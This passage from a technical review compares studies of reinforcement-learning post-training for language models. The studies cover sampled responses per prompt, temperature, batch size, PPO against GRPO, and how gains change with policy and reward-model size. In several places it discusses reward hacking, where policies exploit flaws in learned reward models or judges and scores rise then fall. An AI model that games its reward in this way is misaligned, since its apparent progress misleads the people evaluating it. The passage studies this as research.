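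Shen and colleagues identified another limit besides hacking. The policy model's responses became less varied as training went on, which leaves fewer differences to learn from. They suspect that creative writing and role-play prompts made this worse because the model learned broad differences between responses from them before it had learned finer ones.

### Sixty-four responses in T1

In *T1*, a follow-up with the same first author, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that sampling 64 responses per prompt worked much better than sampling a few. Training Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with 64 responses improved its performance on GPQA by over 6%, compared with around 3% for 4 responses, although the training data contained almost no science. With more responses, the model also reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in fewer steps and wrote longer solutions.

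They also made the responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature. A temperature $\tau$ makes each token's probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is its original probability, so values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.9 reduces the second to 8%, and 1.2 raises it to 14%. The table gives the T1 results in percent. Omni-MATH-500 is a sample of 500 olympiad-level problems.

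| Training temperature | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |

Part of the difference comes from stability. At temperatures of 1.0 or below, training often collapsed after a few steps, apparently because a model that had begun to repeat itself rarely sampled a coherent response that would help it recover. At a temperature of 1.2, excluding the least likely tokens with the min-p filter lowered the AIME score to 11.5%.

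T1 differed from the 2024 study in much more than sampling. Hou, Lv and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on long solutions that include mistakes, corrections and checks. They added a bonus for varied token choices, measured each response's KL penalty relative to that of other responses to the same prompt, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy model. They gave repetitive, overlong or garbled responses a reward of −1. Without this penalty, 16.3% of responses were too long by step 120, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.4% instead of 81.2%.

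The most important change, described in the paper's appendix, is that T1's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, judged against a known solution, with no learned reward model. Hou, Lv and colleagues write that this helps to reduce reward hacking. So T1's results don't show that 64 responses alone would have overcome the earlier plateau, because the change in reward also removed one of the plateau's likely causes.

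The choice of problems made a large number of responses more useful as well. Hou, Lv and colleagues kept about 30,000 mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts but less than 30% of the time. With a reward of 1 or 0, a set of responses that are all right or all wrong gives no information about which to prefer. If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ responses include both kinds is

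$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

If the model solves a problem half the time, a set of 4 responses has an 88% chance of including both right and wrong answers. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, the chance is 34% with 4 responses, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. A learned reward model, by contrast, gives slightly different scores to the responses in almost any set, and normalisation turns even these small differences into a training signal, so the 2024 runs had less need for large sets.

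T1 didn't separate the effect of responses per prompt from that of batch size either. It made an update for every 32 prompts, so with 64 responses per prompt, each batch had 2,048 responses. The 2024 study's 16-response run had the same number of responses per batch, but from 128 prompts.

### Dividing a fixed number of responses

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of responses per prompt from that of batch size. They kept each batch at 768 responses, using fewer prompts when they sampled more responses to each. They trained an 8B model on mathematics with a verifiable reward and estimated each run's ceiling, the share of correct answers the model would approach with unlimited training. The ceiling was 0.585 with 8 responses per prompt, 0.610 with 16, 0.590 with 24 and 0.595 with 32. These figures show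 no trend, and repeated runs of one setting had suggested an error margin of 0.02.

Larger batches did help, raising the ceiling from 0.605 at a batch size of 512 to 0.645 at 2,048. This makes it more likely that batch size produced some of the gains in the 2024 study. However, Khatri and colleagues tested nothing below 8 responses, so they provide little evidence about the step from 1 to 4 responses, where most of those gains occurred. They also trained repeatedly on only about 53,000 problems. Neither their study nor T1 needed close to 200,000 prompts to make progress, so a shortage of prompts probably didn't stop the earlier runs from improving.

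In March 2026, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, treated the choice as a budgeting problem. The total number of responses is

$$C = B \times n \times M$$

where $B$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of responses to each and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch and a budget of about a million responses, a developer can make roughly 4,000 updates with 8 responses per problem, or 60 with 512. Cheng and colleagues tested values of $n$ from 8 to 2,048 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again rewarding correct answers, and checked the trend on two other models.

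Runs with few responses per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many started slowly but kept improving for longer. The best number of responses therefore rose with the training budget, but it stopped rising at 512 on problems that the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts. On problems that the model solved in at most about 6% of attempts, the best number stopped rising at a lower value, because additional responses often went to problems on which the model made no progress. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, 512 responses per problem led to overfitting and 256 worked better.

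Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of more responses per problem to less interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem sets back another. At the same total budget, progress was more even across problems when they sampled 128 responses per problem than when they sampled 8. For a fixed batch size, they advise covering more problems when there is time for only a few updates, and sampling more responses per problem when there is time for many.

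These results are in some tension with those of Khatri and colleagues. On the easier problems, Cheng and colleagues' validation score varied by 9.2% when they changed the number of responses, but by only 1.9% when they changed the number of problems. If only the total batch size mattered, the two changes should have had similar effects. However, Khatri and colleagues tested a much narrower range and expected clearer differences might appear in batches of 2,000 or more.

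*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) conflicts more directly with Cheng and colleagues' results. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1B model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, using either 5 or 64 responses per problem, and both settings reached similar final accuracy on easy and hard problems. The model learned more from each problem with 64 responses, but needed less computation to reach a similar accuracy with 5. Cheng and colleagues would have expected accuracy to level off lower with 5 responses. Differences in model size, problem difficulty or learning rate may explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, whereas Bansal and colleagues left it unchanged, which could have held back training with 64 responses.

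| Study | Reward | Responses per prompt | Batch size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues (2024) | Learned reward model | 1 to 16 | Grew with responses | Most of the gain by 4 |
| Hou, Lv and colleagues | Correct answer | 4 to 64 | Grew with responses | 64 best |
| Khatri and colleagues | Correct answer | 8 to 32 | Fixed | No clear difference |
| Cheng and colleagues | Correct answer | 8 to 2,048 | Both fixed and growing | Best number rose with budget |
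| Bansal and colleagues | Correct answer | 5 and 64 | Grew with responses | Similar final accuracy |

None of the later studies repeated Hou and colleagues' 2024 experiment with a learned reward model, so none contradicts the plateau they found.

### PPO against GRPO

PPO and GRPO differed little in their average 2024 scores, which were within 0.3 points of each other in all four matched settings. GRPO scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher on MMLU in three of the four. PPO scored higher on LiveCodeBench with the 9B reward model, where GRPO with 4 responses did not improve on the SFT model.

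During training, reward rose more steadily under PPO than under GRPO, which moved the policy model much further from the SFT model and lengthened its responses more. GRPO needs less memory, but its longer responses take more computation to generate, so equal scores don't imply equal resource use. The comparison used Hou and colleagues' modified GRPO, and the standard version might have done worse.

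Later work found larger differences between algorithms. Khatri and colleagues compared a clipped objective similar to GRPO's with CISPO, which limits a token's influence on the update but never removes it. CISPO reached a clearly higher performance ceiling in their early tests. But after they had made several other improvements, switching back to the clipped objective mainly slowed training and barely changed the ceiling.

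Numerical precision mattered as much. The program that generates responses and the program that trains the model compute slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the ratio that PPO and GRPO use to limit each step. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher precision in both programs, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

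## Larger policies, the comparison with pretraining, and the study's reception

Hou and colleagues also tested whether RLHF helps larger policy models as much as the 9B model used in the results so far. They trained policy models of 9B to 200B parameters with a fixed reward model and the same training settings, and measured the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. With a 32B reward model, the gain fell steadily from 4.4 points at 9B to 1.9 points at 200B. Larger policy models also gained less with a 200B reward model.

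"Does RLHF Scale?" calls the smaller gains of larger policy models inverse scaling, a term that usually means performance itself gets worse with size. In this study only the gain from RLHF shrank, so a 200B model that gains 1.9 points can still finish far ahead of a 9B model that gains 4.4.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole 2.5-point drop. With the 9B policy model and the 32B reward model, the average gain on these benchmarks was between 4.1 and 4.8 points in all four runs that used PPO or GRPO with 4 or 16 responses per prompt. Those runs share a reward model and test questions, however, so their narrow range understates the uncertainty. If RLHF changes the result on a tenth of the questions, and GPQA and LiveCodeBench have about 400 questions each, the difference between two models' gains has a standard error of roughly 1 point.

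### Three possible explanations

Larger models may simply have less left to improve. The 9B model started at an average of 32.3% on the three benchmarks, so it got 67.7% of the questions wrong, and a gain of 4.4 points removed

$$\frac{4.4}{100-32.3} \approx 6.5\%$$

of its errors. For 1.9 points to be the same share, the 200B model would have had to start near 71%. Hou and colleagues don't give the larger models' starting scores, and their chart shows only gains.

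A starting average near 71% seems too high for a model of that time. In the T1 paper, Hou, Lv and colleagues list GPT-4o at 76.6% on MATH-500 and 53.6% on GPQA. To average 71%, a model with those scores would need about 82% on LiveCodeBench, where the 9B model scored 21%. If the 200B model started at 55%, RLHF removed 4.2% of its errors. So RLHF probably helped the larger model less, even after allowing for its better start, although a strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix.

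Another possibility is that the reward model was too weak for the larger policy model. A stronger model makes subtler mistakes, and training with a reward model that can't detect them will do little to correct them. Hou and colleagues suspect that reward model errors are the general obstacle to scaling. Their scores for the 9B policy model are consistent with this. With PPO and 4 responses per prompt, it gained 2.8 points on these benchmarks with a 9B reward model and 4.5 with a 32B one. The 200B policy model, by contrast, had a reward model about a sixth of its size.

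The drop in gains under the 200B reward model doesn't rule this out. That reward model was about 22 times the size of the smallest policy model but only equal to the largest, so its size advantage still shrank as the policy model grew. A better test would compare a 9B policy and reward model with a 200B policy and reward model. Hou and colleagues don't discuss that comparison.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already found that a larger policy model gained less. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a 6B "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained policy models of 1.2B and 6B against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The 6B policy model started with a higher gold score but gained less before its score peaked. The result was similar with a 3B reward model.

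Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of their 6B policy model and their smaller one peaked at almost the same distance from where each model started. This is evidence against the explanation that larger policy models gain less because they exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner, since the 6B model's gold score should then have peaked earlier. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score, which indicates how much a policy model exploits the reward model, was also nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected a larger model to have less to gain, and were surprised only that it didn't exploit the reward model faster. They tested just two policy sizes, both smaller than any in the 2024 study.

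A third possible explanation is that Hou and colleagues kept the training strategy fixed across sizes, when their 200B model may have needed more updates or a higher learning rate. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 6B policy model moved less far from its starting point than the 1.2B one in the same number of steps. Hou and colleagues report how far the policy model moved only when comparing algorithms, not model sizes.

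### Larger gains with checked answers

The T1 results show the opposite pattern. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent after supervised fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning with rewards based on correct answers.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Omni-MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 4.1 → 9.2 | 60.2 → 65.8 | 20.0 → 24.4 | 37.2 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.3 → 30.5 | 77.2 → 87.4 | 28.5 → 38.6 | 42.3 → 48.3 |
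| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.9 → 50.6 | 83.4 → 92.4 | 34.6 → 49.6 | 49.5 → 56.1 |

On AIME, the gain from reinforcement learning rose from 5.1 points at 9B to 20.2 at 14B and 25.7 at 32B. On MATH-500, the 32B model gained 9.0 points, slightly less than the 14B model's 10.2, but it had fewer errors to correct. Reinforcement learning removed 54% of its errors, compared with 45% at 14B and 14% at 9B. The share of errors removed rose with model size on all four benchmarks.

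These models differed in more than size. The 9B model belongs to another family, and the 32B model could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others had a limit of 10,240. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 5.5-point difference between the two Qwen gains amounts to less than two problems.

The 9B row is the closest comparison with the 2024 study, which also used GLM models. T1's recipe added 5.6 points on MATH-500, hardly more than the 5.3 points that PPO with the 32B reward model had added on MATH. On GPQA it added 0.9 points, compared with 4.5 to 6.1 in the earlier runs with that reward model, but T1's training data contained almost no science and its model started from a higher score. T1's large gains were on Qwen models, so part of the contrast between the two papers may come from the starting models, in addition to the changes in reward and sampling.

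Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared sizes within one family. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and ran each configuration three times. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model got wrong, $L$, with

$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

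where $D$ is the amount of training data, $N$ is the model's size and $E(N)$ sets the overall level of error for that size. The exponent $k(N)$ measures how quickly errors fall. It rises with size towards a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of that limit at size $N_0$.

Each doubling of the data multiplies the error rate by $2^{-k(N)}$. For the base models, which had no instruction tuning before the experiment, Tan and colleagues estimated $K_{\max}=0.163$ and $N_0$ = 17 billion parameters from models with up to 32B parameters. At these values, a doubling removes 3.2% of the remaining errors at 7B, 7.1% at 32B and 8.7% at 72B. The fit closely predicted the 72B model's progress, and a formula of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

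Larger models learned more from the same data, although the advantage grew slowly beyond 32B. With limited computation, the 32B model at first did better than the 72B model because it could complete more training steps. Using an alternative fit based on early training, Tan and colleagues estimated that the models could gain a total of 18.8 points at 7B, 25.2 at 14B, 32.8 at 32B and 30.8 at 72B. The slight fall from 32B to 72B resembles the trend Hou and colleagues reported, but the gains are many times larger. These figures come from problems like those in training, whereas Hou and colleagues' average included code and science, on which Tan and colleagues' scores barely changed.

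### Policy size with a learned judge

Neither T1 nor Tan and colleagues used a learned reward model, so their results can't show whether a weak one holds back a large policy model. Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments provide better evidence. They used 4B judges to train policy models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and rated the stories with their larger Gold judge.

With the Answer-Only judge, larger policy models got higher ratings. The average over each run's five best points was 1467 for the 4B policy model and 1645 for the 8B one, a difference that corresponds to the 8B model winning 74% of comparisons. This doesn't show that the 8B model gained more from reinforcement learning, because a larger model probably writes better stories before any such training.

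With the Thinking judge, the 8B policy model reached the highest rating but began to decline much sooner, at around step 130. The 4B model peaked at step 320, and the two smaller models peaked at about step 460, close to the end of training. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policy models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect, but they measured distance from the starting model, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps.

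The best way to divide 12 billion parameters between a policy model and a judge also depended on the type of judge. With Answer-Only judges, an 8B policy model and a 4B judge scored 1645, against 1513 for the reverse. With Thinking judges, a 4B policy model and an 8B judge did better, scoring 1488 against 1402. A larger policy model therefore seems to need a reward model that stays reliable as training continues. This is consistent with the idea that a weak reward model reduced the gains in the 2024 study, but testing that directly would require measuring gains on the same tasks.

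### Does RLHF scale worse than pretraining?

Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. They ran no pretraining experiments, so they rely on earlier scaling laws for pretraining loss. The comparison is qualitative because they measured accuracy rather than loss, and did not put their experiments on a common scale of computation or fit a curve to the results.

Diminishing returns alone don't distinguish RLHF from pretraining. When pretraining loss follows a power law, each doubling of computation reduces it by the same fraction, so each improvement is smaller than the last and takes twice as much additional computation. The stages also differ greatly in how much computation they use. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for its pretraining. Even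 if its gains level off early, a stage that small could improve a model more per GPU-hour than additional pretraining would.

Khatri and colleagues did fit a curve for reinforcement learning:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems after computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply accuracy rises. They chose this form over a power law because it gave more stable fits. It also suits accuracy, which can't exceed 100%.

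Suppose a model starts at 0.3, its ceiling is 0.6 and $B=1$. Accuracy is 0.45 at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 0.54 with four times that computation and 0.58 with sixteen times. The first fourfold increase adds 9 points and the next adds 4. Returns diminish quickly, but someone who knows the curve can predict all of these values. Plotted against training steps, the curve rises fast and then plateaus, much as Hou and colleagues describe their own results. Such a plateau shows that most of the available gain comes early, not that training is unpredictable.

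To test their predictions, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the remaining results closely followed it. They also trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger model with 16 groups of parameters, called experts, that uses only some of them for each token. Scout passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher estimated ceiling.

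Better training methods can also raise a model's maximum performance. With an output limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the 8B model improved more slowly at first but eventually reached higher accuracy, so the lower limit would have looked better in a short experiment.

All these runs used verifiable rewards, and the formula can't describe a score that rises and then falls. With a learned reward model, that is what Gao and colleagues observed. They fitted the gold score of a policy model during reinforcement learning with

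$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, after which further training makes the responses worse. In their experiments, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew while $\beta$ fell smoothly, so a larger reward model gave a later and higher peak. RLHF can therefore follow a predictable curve without improving indefinitely. Gao and colleagues' gold score is synthetic, however, and nobody has fitted this formula to the 2024 results.

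Predictions may also be less reliable outside the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that how well a fitted curve predicts later performance depends on the training data mixture and the test subject. Their experiments also suggest why reinforcement learning might reach a ceiling set partly by pretraining. After training on mathematics, a 14B model used an average of 2.66 distinct solution strategies per question, down from 3.24. Its accuracy with one attempt often rose, especially in mathematics, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. Much of the training seems to have made some existing strategies more likely at the expense of others.

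One exception was BoxNet, a task the starting model rarely solved. One-attempt accuracy on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's responses also used a strategy absent from 16 samples of the starting model, although more samples might have included it.

Training data also plays a different role in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems. Repeating a set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting. Reinforcement learning could therefore keep improving a model without many new problems, so Hou and colleagues' finding that more prompts added little does not necessarily mean that more training is useless.

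### Citations and publication status

The T1 paper contains the clearest response to the study and shares three of its authors, Zhenyu Hou, Jie Tang and Yuxiao Dong. It cites the study as evidence that reinforcement learning had produced modest improvements in complex reasoning, and says the study shows that "traditional methods are not scalable". This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 abstract, which says that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, but the 2024 paper's discussion also states that current RLHF methods "do not scale". T1's wording omits the improvements the study found from larger reward models, more varied reward model data and a moderate number of responses per prompt.

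Neither Tan and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues cite "Does RLHF Scale?", although both groups tested how policy size affects reinforcement learning.

The study is best treated as a preprint. One personal web page lists it under ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, but the T1 paper, published at ICML later that year, cites it as a preprint. That citation may be out of date.
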